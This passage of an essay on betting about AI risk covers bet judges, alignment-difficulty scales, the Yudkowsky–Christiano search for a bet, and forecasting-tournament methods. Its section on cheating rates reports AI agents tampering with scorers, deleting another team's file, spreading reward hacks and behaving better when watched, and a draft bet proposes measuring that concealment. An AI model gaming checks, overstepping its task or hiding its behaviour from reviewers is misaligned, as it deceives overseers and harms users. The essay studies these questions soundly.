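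Hanson and Fox did not name a judge. Their bet is void if its terms "make little sense" by then, for example because nobody can say which devices control which others. They agreed to tolerate modest ambiguity. Within days they had to clarify what "based on emulations" means, and a reader asked what would happen if humans controlled the machines.

| Bet | Threshold | Who or what decides | If the terms break down |
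|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | Output per American up 15% within a year | A BEA data series | An arbiter chosen later |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output up fourfold or down by half | Caplan, or a substitute he named | Caplan interprets them |
| Hanson against Fox | Machines control more computing power than humans do | Nobody named | The bet is void |

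A data series is hard to dispute, but it may stop measuring the right thing in a transformed economy. A human judge can adapt, but the parties have to trust that person for decades. One suggestion in the discussion of Fox's post was to list 20 respected younger people and ask them in 2040 what they think. This makes the bet less dependent on any one person, but the parties are then betting on what those 20 people will believe.

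### The pessimist needs the judge to survive

A pessimist can be right about a catastrophe and still not win the bet, because the judge may not survive. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* is about a catastrophe that most people would survive. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, objected that if AI killed that many people, it would in most cases kill everyone. A "yes" buyer is therefore betting on a much narrower event, in which AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold still operates and can pay out.

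For example, suppose traders put the chance of such a catastrophe at 6% but expect Manifold to survive only one in six such catastrophes. "Yes" then pays in 1% of futures, "no" pays in 94%, and nobody gets anything in the other 5%. The fair price of "yes" is about 1%, so anyone who read the price as a probability would understate the traders' estimate of the risk by a factor of six. On a market where "yes" requires a billion deaths, another Manifold commenter wrote that very few people expect the site to exist if that happens.

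The same problem affects bets on when a particular website will declare that superintelligence has arrived. The side that expects it soon needs the AI to exist, the website to still be operating, and its staff to recognize the AI as superintelligent, all before the deadline. If any of these fails, the other side wins.

A void clause removes only part of this disadvantage. Suppose a pessimist gives himself a 50% chance of being right, but thinks the judge will be gone in two fifths of those cases. He then has a 30% chance of collecting. If the optimist wins when the judge is missing, the pessimist has a 70% chance of losing and needs odds of about 2.3 to 1 to break even. Voiding the bet in that case lowers his chance of losing to 50%, but he still needs about 1.7 to 1.

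### Alignment difficulty has no unit

Someone could at least measure doom by counting survivors or adding up output, but nobody has a unit for the difficulty of alignment. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, compared it informally with other projects, from building a steam engine to solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Years of work by human researchers would be hard to use as a unit once AIs do much of the research, because a problem that would have taken a thousand people twenty years might take a team of AI agents a month.

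Survival is poor evidence about how hard alignment is, because people may survive even if it is hard, either by working extremely hard on it or by not building the AI. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving when alignment is easy and a 50% chance when it is hard, survival favors the "easy" view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. Doom would favor the "hard" view by a ratio of 10, but nobody would be alive to learn from it.

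A later deadline would make survival more informative. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* depends on whether anyone is alive within the 24 months after advanced AI begins to earn a larger share of world output than human labor does. Nobody could then attribute survival to AI being too weak to kill anyone. But traders are betting on whether Yudkowsky will then admit that he was wrong, which they give a 34% chance. That depends on his character as well as on the facts.

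Tests of AI behavior come sooner, but after a good result, the developers may have succeeded or the AI may have learned to hide what it would do if it could get away with it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are largely sufficient; intermediate scenarios, where preventing catastrophe takes a substantial effort; and pessimistic scenarios, where the problem is essentially unsolvable. It warns that the pessimistic scenarios may look like the optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. A bet that falls due before then could therefore go to the optimist even if the pessimist is right.

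Someone on Manifold tried to make these scenarios checkable by creating a market on which one Anthropic will endorse, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* It resolves based on the company's first official statement before 2030 that expresses the equivalent of more than 80% confidence in one scenario. The market's creator has to interpret the statement and has promised not to bet. In April 2025, traders gave 56% to the intermediate scenario, 29% to no such statement, 11% to the optimistic scenario and 4% to the pessimistic one.

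Letting Anthropic decide the outcome produces a winner, but the company has a large commercial interest in the answer. The pessimistic scenario implies that nobody should build very advanced AI, so Anthropic could hardly endorse it and continue its work unchanged. A low price for that scenario may reflect Anthropic's incentives more than the difficulty of alignment.

### Scales based on techniques and stories

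Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks the problem on a finer scale, by the least sophisticated technique that would be enough to align a transformative AI. At level 1, AIs behave well by default. At level 2, training them on human ratings of their behavior is enough. Level 4 requires methods for supervising work that unaided humans can't check, and level 6 requires tools that look for deception inside the AI. At level 8, systems become too dangerous to experiment on, so researchers need a theory in advance, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. Martin suspects large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

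This is the most promising scale for a bet because it refers to things that researchers do. But developers use several techniques at once. If an AI trained with human ratings, AI supervision and internal monitoring turns out to be safe, the difficulty was at most 6, but it might have been 2. To find out, someone would have to build an equally powerful AI using human ratings alone and see whether it caused a disaster. Even an apparent success at level 2 wouldn't settle the bet, because Martin points out that a technique that isn't good enough will still make an AI *look* aligned in the short term.

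*How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to Martin's scale, tries to work out which observations to expect at each level, from simple cheating to deception. A bet would need observations like these, and they would have to occur while the AI is still too weak to be dangerous.

The options in Yudkowsky's market on okay outcomes are scenarios rather than levels. Option C is that alignment turns out to be less difficult, dangerous and slow than Yudkowsky predicts, which defines difficulty relative to his own opinion. Option J is that some simple training method works, which would seem to make C true as well. The market closes in 2200, when few of its traders can expect to be alive.

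The prices have been unstable. In December 2025, option E led on Manifold with 33%. In that story, nobody manages to align the AI, but its strange motives happen to produce a universe full of cheerful life. By February 2026, option J led with 19%, so E had lost at least 14 points in about two months, though nothing had happened that could show which story was true. Prices that far from settlement mostly reflect who has traded recently.

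AI models could also act as judges. *Request for comments on AI related prediction market ideas* proposes this for several markets, including one on whether making AI *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction, produces safe results. It also proposes checking the AIs' verdicts against expert opinion and forecasts of doom. But such a market is supposed to improve on those forecasts, and a misaligned judge might have reasons to declare the alignment problem solved.

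### What cheating rates measure

Testers can already measure how often AI agents cheat. At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

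Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The tests are small, so the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so a bet that it would stay below 5% could easily be won or lost by luck.

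This has advantages as a quantity to bet on. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't simply train on them, and it funds its public tests itself. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a careful bettor would want an independent check.

It is much less clear that the number measures alignment difficulty. Every company faces roughly the same problem, but their rates differ by a factor of almost 80, so the rates must largely reflect what each company did about cheating and how much it cared. An optimist can cite the 0.8% as proof that a company can nearly eliminate the behavior if it tries, while a pessimist can reply that the company has eliminated only the cheating that testers know how to catch.

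The rate also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Definitions differ too. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions that are outside a task's scope or against the rules, and treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

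Small changes in wording can matter even more. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which one of OpenAI's Astra models was told it was being tested on its own ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", it did so in only 1 of 10 games. He concluded that the model may have misunderstood the rule rather than knowingly broken it. A commenter replied that an AI that needs such exact wording is dangerous anyway, because users can't try every phrasing.

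Pessimists and optimists probably wouldn't predict very different rates over the next year or two. Companies want agents that customers can trust, so both sides should expect the best models to cheat less in tests. Perhaps an optimist gives an 85% chance that the lowest rate on the tracker will still be under 1% in a year, and a pessimist gives 70%. If it is, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 in the optimist's favor, and an onlooker who began with a 10% credence in the pessimist's view should lower it to about 8.4%.

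*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that petty cheating is a warning about behavior when more is at stake. This view gives some reason to expect more disagreement, but someone who holds it could still expect the rate of petty cheating to fall.

### A draft bet on alignment

A better bet would try to measure concealment directly by comparing how an AI behaves when it expects someone to check its work and when it doesn't. The terms might be as follows.

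- **Models:** the three most capable models released to the public in 2028, according to an index that the parties name now.
- **Test:** an independent tester gives each model 1,000 new tasks twice, once with a notice that a reviewer will check every step and once with no sign of a reviewer.
- **Result:** the pessimist wins if at least two of the models cheat more often without the notice, by 5 percentage points or more. Otherwise the optimist wins.
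- **Void clause:** both get their money back if the tester can't get access to the models or no longer exists.

The tester would need a reliable way to spot cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and builds ways to cheat into the tasks so that a program can detect their use. With 1,000 runs of each kind, luck would seldom produce a gap of 5 points. Both parties should still be alive in 2029, so putting their stakes in escrow would not make the bet pointless.

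The optimist would object to the result clause. A notice about a reviewer may also make the rules clearer, so a gap could come from misunderstanding, as in Hoang's chess games. Two careless companies could lose the bet for him while a third showed that the problem was easy to fix. He might ask to count only the model with the smallest gap, or to give the developers three months to remove the gap.

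The pessimist would object that an AI clever enough to hide its intentions may realize that the tasks without a reviewer are also part of a test, and behave as well on them as on the reviewed tasks. She could then lose the bet because the AI hid its intentions so well. She would also say that the models of 2028 may still be too weak to show the failures she fears, which on Martin's scale appear only above level 7, after a sudden jump in ability. Finally, she would argue that the three months developers get to close the gap would let them teach the AI to hide better.

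The parties could settle some of these points by bargaining over the odds. Suppose that, after the amendments, she gives herself a 40% chance of winning and he gives her 30%. If they split the difference, she puts up $350 against his $650, and each expects to gain $50. That is very little for a test that requires 6,000 runs. If she wins, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and the onlooker who began at 10% should move to about 13%.

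## The search for a near-term bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, spent many hours in an online chat looking for a bet that would be settled before the end of the world. They disagreed sharply about how AI would transform or end the world, and Christiano let Yudkowsky choose almost any subject. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at Open Philanthropy, kept suggesting terms. Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually gave different probabilities for one event, involving a mathematics contest for high-school students, but staked no money on it.

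### Two accounts of how powerful AI arrives

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began with Christiano's 2018 essay on *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so people would live through obvious upheaval before the most powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until everybody suddenly died.

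Christiano mainly argued that somebody always builds a slightly worse version first. If one AI can turn itself into a superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier would already have done it in a month. He also thought that big leaps happen mostly in neglected fields. A large laboratory can easily overtake a lone programmer's Go program, but not an industry that has spent trillions on research.

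Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse version but denied that its effect would be nearly as large. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. He also pointed to nuclear chain reactions. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after 10,000 rounds, but if the average is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of the economy. He thought the company that ended the world might well already have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later.

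Like Yudkowsky and unlike LeCun, Christiano worried about misaligned AI. But he thought the danger had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff, while Yudkowsky thought speed caused much of it. An onlooker could therefore learn something about doom from a bet on takeoff only if they shared Yudkowsky's view of that connection.

### Why they made the same forecasts

Christiano wanted to bet because he was tired of hearing that reality kept surprising people who reasoned as he did. He argued that if his way of thinking was so bad, Yudkowsky should be able to name some future events that Christiano would predict wrongly.

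Yudkowsky expected that if he proposed betting on a trend, Christiano would want to bet the same way. For example, he might point out that AI was taking less and less time to get from matching ordinary people at a task to beating everyone, and offer to bet that this time would keep shrinking. Christiano would look at the same data, call it a fine trend and bet on it too. Yudkowsky would protest, "No that is MY trend", Christiano would reply that anyone may follow trends, and there would be no bet. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky kept returning to the same difficulty in this session, which was that Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought his own view fitted the present world very well and the other's would have done worse at predicting it.

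Knowing the same history can leave Yudkowsky and Christiano with little to bet on. Suppose that, before seeing any data, one would expect 95% of AI trends to hold for another year on Christiano's view and 75% on Yudkowsky's. But both men know the field's history. If 88 of the last 100 trends held, Christiano might say 89% for next year and Yudkowsky 86%. If the next trend holds, the likelihood ratio is 1.03 in Christiano's favor. If it breaks, the ratio is about 1.3 in Yudkowsky's. On a contract that pays $1 if the trend holds, priced at 87.5 cents, halfway between their estimates, each would expect to make 1.5 cents.

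The 88 trends that held should favor one view over the other, but nobody had written down in advance what either view implied, so each man could say his had implied something close to 88. Yudkowsky thought betting would be easier if neither of them could look at graphs over time and they knew only the values for, say, 2010 and 2011. That would require two people who understood their theories of AI but knew little about its recent history.

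Yudkowsky was more interested in cases where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Christiano said he would happily bet against them on machine learning, and that Yudkowsky could copy their numbers. Such bets could show that Christiano knew the field well, but they would be a much weaker test of Yudkowsky's theory, because he would be defending someone else's forecast.

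### Offers to bet on almost anything

Christiano listed things he would bet on, including benchmark scores, wages, the size of various industries, progress in robotics, and the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years. He liked betting on numbers because two people will nearly always disagree at least slightly about a number. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think he knew what the numbers would be.

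Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a bet over Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its revenue every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. He thought he might bet on anything except Christiano's curve. Christiano didn't think that was a fair division, because a big jump in value would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, but a flop wouldn't.

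With invented numbers, this looks like a reasonable bet. Suppose both men give stagnation 30%, while Christiano gives smooth growth 60% and a jump 10%, and Yudkowsky gives them 40% and 30%. Stagnation would favor neither man, smooth growth would favor Christiano by a factor of 1.5, and a jump would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 3. But they also had to agree on what to measure, and they stopped discussing this without agreeing. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep revenue low even if the product became extremely useful. Christiano thought revenue might also be unfair to Yudkowsky because programmers take time to adopt a new tool, so revenue could rise smoothly even if the tool's ability had jumped.

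Christiano's one clear prediction about a company was that Nvidia couldn't keep charging so much more for its chips than they cost to make, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, so Christiano was in effect betting against the stock market. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world, which counts against Christiano's judgment of the chip business but is hardly evidence about takeoff. The two sides' investments didn't show a disagreement either, since Christiano had put a lot of his savings into AI companies and Yudkowsky believed that Soares had bought shares in them too.

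### A portfolio of trends

Cotra suggested betting on how many AI benchmarks in a basket would beat their trends within two or three years. Researchers already had graphs of how scores rose as models got bigger, so a break in the trend would be visible. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected any measurable trend to continue, at least for the next point on the graph, partly because developers aim at whatever score gets measured. It would be much harder to bet on people's general sense of how intelligent an AI seems, though that would also be harder to game.

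A bet on a basket of trends suited Yudkowsky's view better than a bet on a single benchmark, because he expected progress to jump above some trends but didn't know which ones. He admitted that he couldn't have named Go as an exception in 2015. He said he might buy insurance on a portfolio of trends if Christiano would sell it cheaply enough.

Suppose Christiano makes ten narrow predictions and gives each a 90% chance, so he expects nine to come true. His opponent expects only seven to come true but can't say which three will fail, so gives each a 70% chance. If the predictions are independent, the possible results look like this.

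| Predictions that come true | Christiano's probability | Opponent's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 12 for Christiano |
| 9 | 39% | 12% | 3.2 for Christiano |
| 8 | 19% | 23% | 1.2 for the opponent |
| 7 | 6% | 27% | 4.6 for the opponent |
| 6 or fewer | 1% | 35% | 27 for the opponent |

A single prediction that came true would give a ratio of only 1.3, so the portfolio is far more informative. Both sides also have reason to bet on it. If Christiano sells his opponent a policy on each prediction that costs $2 and pays $10 if the prediction fails, the opponent pays $20 in all and expects to collect $30. Christiano expects to pay out $10, so each expects to gain $10.

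The result would mean much less if the predictions tended to fail together. One new algorithm could push all ten trends upward at once, and the portfolio would then be little better than a single bet. The bigger problem is that Christiano and Yudkowsky might not arrive at probabilities as different as 90% and 70%, because both would value the policies by looking at how often such trends had broken before. If they both arrived at 85%, the policies would be worth $1.50 to each of them and neither would gain by trading.

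Yudkowsky suspected he might turn down such a portfolio himself. He thought it could still be useful for Christiano to offer one, because other people might be surprised at how unpredictable Christiano thought the world was.

### One idea worth more than four times the compute

Christiano then said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, any single clever idea improved AI by more than spending four times as much on computing power would. This sounded more promising to Yudkowsky, who thought he was extremely likely to win a bet on it.

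They tried it on the *transformer*, the 2017 design that nearly all modern language models are based on. The figures Christiano took from the original paper suggested that the transformer matched older translation methods with about 100 times less computation for English to German, and about 10 times less for English to French. That was more than he had expected, and he counted it as evidence against his view. But he thought such gains would keep shrinking as the field became more crowded. He said it would be a significant strike against him if DeepMind beat its rival Google Brain at translation by a factor of ten in computing power the following year.

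Yudkowsky proposed a hypothetical case to see what Christiano would ask about it. In this case, DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023 that seems about as good as a human, along with a graph showing that it matched the previous best system using 12 times less computation. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translation was by then, whether anyone else had been working on long texts, and whether the market was large compared with the cost of the research. Yudkowsky added that the graph might use a year-old record as its baseline and include somebody else's improvement. He also doubted that anyone would publish such a comparison for an expensive model.

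The two men probably disagreed enough here to make a bet worthwhile. If Christiano gave a tenfold gain within five years a 10% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 4 in Yudkowsky's favor if it happened and 1.5 in Christiano's favor if it didn't. However, they couldn't find a clean way to judge the outcome. Benchmark trends were easy to judge, but the two hardly disagreed about them.

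Yudkowsky's position also became weaker as he explained it. He was confident that many more ideas as good as the transformer remained to be found, but less sure that anybody was being paid to look for them. His view allowed for frequent breakthroughs but didn't require them, so several years without one would have been only weak evidence against it.

### Bets that only one side could win

Yudkowsky also looked for events that would make him concede. If companies spent more than $50 billion on training a single model, he would begin to think the world looked a little more like Christiano's. If they spent $10 trillion, he would be much more convinced of this. In another conversation that month, he guessed that such a training run was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own.

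A ratio of 20 is very large, but it applies only if the event happens. If Christiano gave a $10 trillion training run by 2030 a 2% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 0.1%, the ratio would be 20 in Christiano's favor if the run happened, but only 1.02 in Yudkowsky's favor if it didn't. Yudkowsky complained that such tests let Christiano win but gave him no way to win. Christiano didn't expect to pass them in time either, and later wrote that he didn't think anyone would spend $10 trillion on one model until humanity had already faced down the risk from misaligned AI.

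When Christiano described an AI industry with trillions of dollars invested and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has since moved toward that level, with the largest American technology companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This is some evidence for Christiano, but neither man gave a probability for spending in the hundreds of billions, so nobody can say how strong it is.

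A bet on economic growth has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before doom, which Christiano thought very likely. The terms could have excluded a rebound from a pandemic, as Yudkowsky wanted, but he still could not win until doom, when winning would be no use to him. Christiano saw this at once and said they shouldn't finalize the bet until Yudkowsky had some way to win before doom.

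Christiano later tried to fix the bet. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, clearly caused by automation. Yudkowsky would win as soon as the end looked too close for four such years to fit in, for example if growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano admitted this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would still win only just before the end. If Yudkowsky gave the four years of growth a 5% chance and they didn't happen, the ratio in his favor would be less than 1.3, and he might have to wait until 2045 for that result.

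Yudkowsky also asked Christiano what he thought could not happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano answered, roughly, that he ruled out only things powerful enough to have caused the doubling themselves. This followed from his theory, but it gave them nothing to bet on before the doubling.

Yudkowsky suggested that, instead of betting, he and Christiano talk freely about what they expected from AI over the next three years and have somebody review the conversation afterwards. If one of them endorsed the other's prediction, it would not count for either when it came true. A prediction they shared would not be evidence for one's view over the other's.

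### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found their one scored disagreement in November 2021, in the comments under the published conversations. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which high-school students try to solve six very hard problems. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all if AI made shocking progress at proving theorems in 2023 and won a gold medal in 2024. Christiano said this would surprise him at about the 1% level. After some thought, he put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 4%.

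A reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that and said that his own probability was at least 16%.

Christiano then went through the previous ten olympiads, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would have done. He found that solving four problems had been enough for gold more often than he had remembered. He thought gold would have been unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in four, and within reach in two. He raised his forecast to 8%, but kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. A little research into publicly available facts had cut the ratio between the two men's forecasts from 4 to 2.

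In February 2022, Christiano published the final probabilities, 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for himself, and worked out the score. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, which is one bit for Yudkowsky. If none did, it would be 92/84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit for Christiano. By his own probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Christiano, by his, could expect to gain about 0.04. Either would have needed twenty or more independent bets like this one to expect a full bit.

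Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, people who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader objected that this was far too strong, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would give gold an even higher chance than Yudkowsky did. If so, a person could take Yudkowsky's side of the bet without sharing any of his ideas about takeoff.

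The deadline caused some confusion. Yudkowsky had originally talked about whether an AI would have the capability by the end of 2025. Testers could check this using past problems that the AI hadn't seen. Christiano required an AI built before an olympiad to win gold at that olympiad. Since the contest takes place in July, an AI built in autumn 2025 could have satisfied Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's.

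The ambiguity also mattered to people trading on the result. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its title first said "by 2025", which could be read as excluding the 2025 contest, and changed to "by the end of 2025" in July 2024. Early in 2025, with the price at about 81%, traders argued over whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano settled the question by saying he would now judge only by the 2025 olympiad and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

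In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AIs had achieved gold-medal scores at that year's olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The traders' dispute no longer mattered, because both companies had used the new problems. The challenge that inspired the bet had required the model's weights to be released, which neither company did, but both men had waived that condition in 2021. The market's price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and Manifold resolved the market on December 9.

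By Christiano's scoring, the result was one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. An onlooker who had given that view a 10% chance and took the two forecasts at face value should have moved to about 18%. But both AIs had failed on the sixth problem, the hardest under Christiano's rules, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. He had said in 2022 that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

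How the AIs won also matters. Yudkowsky had suspected that progress in theorem proving depended on finding a key trick, like the search method behind AlphaGo. But he had also foreseen that Christiano might explain a gold medal by saying that somebody had finally used a model 100 times larger. The winners were large language models from two of the richest laboratories in the world, and they wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Christiano's view allows for rapid progress when heavy spending reaches a field that had previously received little. He was wrong about how soon that would happen in mathematics, which is a smaller mistake than being wrong about takeoff.

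### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky had already proposed a harder mathematical test in September 2021, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He thought that an AI might prove it while the economy was still growing normally. A proof wouldn't make anyone much money, so it played no part in Christiano's story of steadily growing profits and investment.

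Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%, which would have made the ratio of their probabilities nearly 3. Yudkowsky replied that he was confident the growth wouldn't come before the end of the world, but not that the proof would. He put the chance of a proof before the end at about 40% if the end came within roughly five years, and at 65% if it took longer. He explained that if things moved fast, people might never get around to that problem, or might not announce that they had solved it.

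A proof found with AI came in November 2026, when world output was growing at roughly 3% a year. The event Christiano had given a one-in-three chance had therefore happened. Yudkowsky's event had also happened, because the world had not ended.

Yudkowsky's 65% and Christiano's 33% are probabilities of different events, so dividing one by the other doesn't justify awarding Yudkowsky another bit. Christiano's was for a proof before fast growth, and Yudkowsky's was for a proof before the end of the world. Any proof that comes before fast growth also comes before the end, so Yudkowsky's probability for Christiano's event can't have been higher than the figures he gave, and it may have been lower. He worried that over a long period growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI, and wanted an independent forecast of that before he would bet even at 80%.

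The ratio in his favor is therefore at most 1.2 using his lower figure and 1.95 using his higher one, so the onlooker who began at 10% should move to at most 12% or 18%, respectively. The higher figure seems more appropriate, because the world had not ended when the proof arrived a little over five years after the conversation. But Yudkowsky never said how likely he thought the shorter timeline was. If he had given it a lot of weight, the world's survival would count against him and offset some of what he gained from the proof.

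Christiano's one in three was not very firm either. When he and colleagues returned to the subject the next day, he said a proof would not be that surprising. He didn't know how hard formal mathematics was compared with the useful things AI might do, and he expected 7% growth to come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first. If he had changed his probability to 50%, the ratio would have been no higher than 1.3.

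Yudkowsky had his own doubts about the test. He thought the Riemann hypothesis might be unusually well suited to existing methods while those methods were still a long way from general intelligence, in which case a proof would be weak evidence about how close the end was. He could also imagine a proof so stunning that Jeff Bezos would put $50 billion into training a successor, which would then end the world.

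Onlookers also shouldn't simply multiply the ratio from the proof by the ratio from the olympiad, because rapid progress in AI mathematics lay behind both results. Anyone who had watched AIs win gold in 2025 would have thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis more likely, whichever view of takeoff they held. Suppose that after the olympiad Christiano would have raised his probability of a proof to 60% and Yudkowsky his to 70%. The ratio from the proof would then have been less than 1.2, and an onlooker already at 18% would have moved to about 21%.

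## What forecasting tournaments show about near-term tests of long-run risk

Yudkowsky and Christiano scored only a single event. A forecasting tournament collects many people's answers to many questions, so it has a better chance of showing whether people who forecast the near future accurately tend to share a view on AI doom. But tournaments depend on rewarding accuracy, and nobody could collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction.

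### What a market on extinction measures

A "yes" share in a market on human extinction can never pay its holder because, as with an ordinary bet on doom, nobody would be left to collect. Someone who thinks doom is 60% likely should buy "yes" only if she expects to resell it at a higher price before the deadline. If everyone cared only about the final payment, the price would be zero whatever they believed about the risk.

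Real prices stay above zero partly because traders who push them down earn little and wait years to collect. In September 2024, traders on Manifold gave a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, according to the list of related markets on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. At that price, "no" cost 93 cents for each dollar it would pay in 2030, a return of about 1.4% a year. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere wouldn't buy "no" until the price of "yes" reached about 19%. Manifold's play money earns no interest, but traders can still use it on questions that settle next month. Two things unrelated to the likelihood of doom therefore affect the price of "yes". Nobody can collect on it if humanity is wiped out, which pushes the price down, and the long wait to collect on "no" keeps it from falling to zero.

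A second Manifold market covered almost the same question, but its terms said it would be cancelled in 2027. Cancelling a market returns the traders' stakes, so a pessimist could buy "yes" without expecting to lose by it. That market stood at 12%, five points above the first, as one would expect if the missing payment held the first price down. But nobody could profit from correcting an implausible price in the second market, so it was closer to an opinion poll weighted by how much play money each person had.

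### Paying people to predict each other

Another approach is to pay forecasters now, based on how their forecasts compare with other people's. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate groups and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

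Forecasters rewarded for matching one another could settle on a worse answer than careful work would give. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all model the problem carefully and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. All three outcomes are stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. If two of them know that the third always does the careful work, only the careful answer is stable, provided they all expect that work to lead to the same number.

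The method also discourages people from using private information. A forecaster who has found an obscure article has reason to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Friends in opposite groups could still agree on their answers in advance, so the organizers have to keep members anonymous.

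To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten things for the end of that month, such as Covid cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for being closest to the truth, another competed for prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored against the truth did slightly better than the group scored against the panel.

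That is a good result for questions about the same month, but skilled forecasters mostly agree about those. Suppose Alice puts doom at 60% and expects the other group's median to be 1%. She scores best by answering 1%, which hides her disagreement from the organizers. The method also can't correct a mistake that both groups share. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend it for questions like this one, but they concede that the gains may be modest and limited to horizons of one to five years.

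### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the other group with a later forecaster. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 2%, the market will have 50 participants on average. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, and everyone except the last few earns money for moving the market toward it. If someone changes the market's probability from *a* to *b*, and the final forecast is *c*, their score is

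*c* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

At $100 per point, someone who moves the market from 10% to 20% earns $12.55 if it ends at 30% and loses $3.67 if it ends back at 10%.

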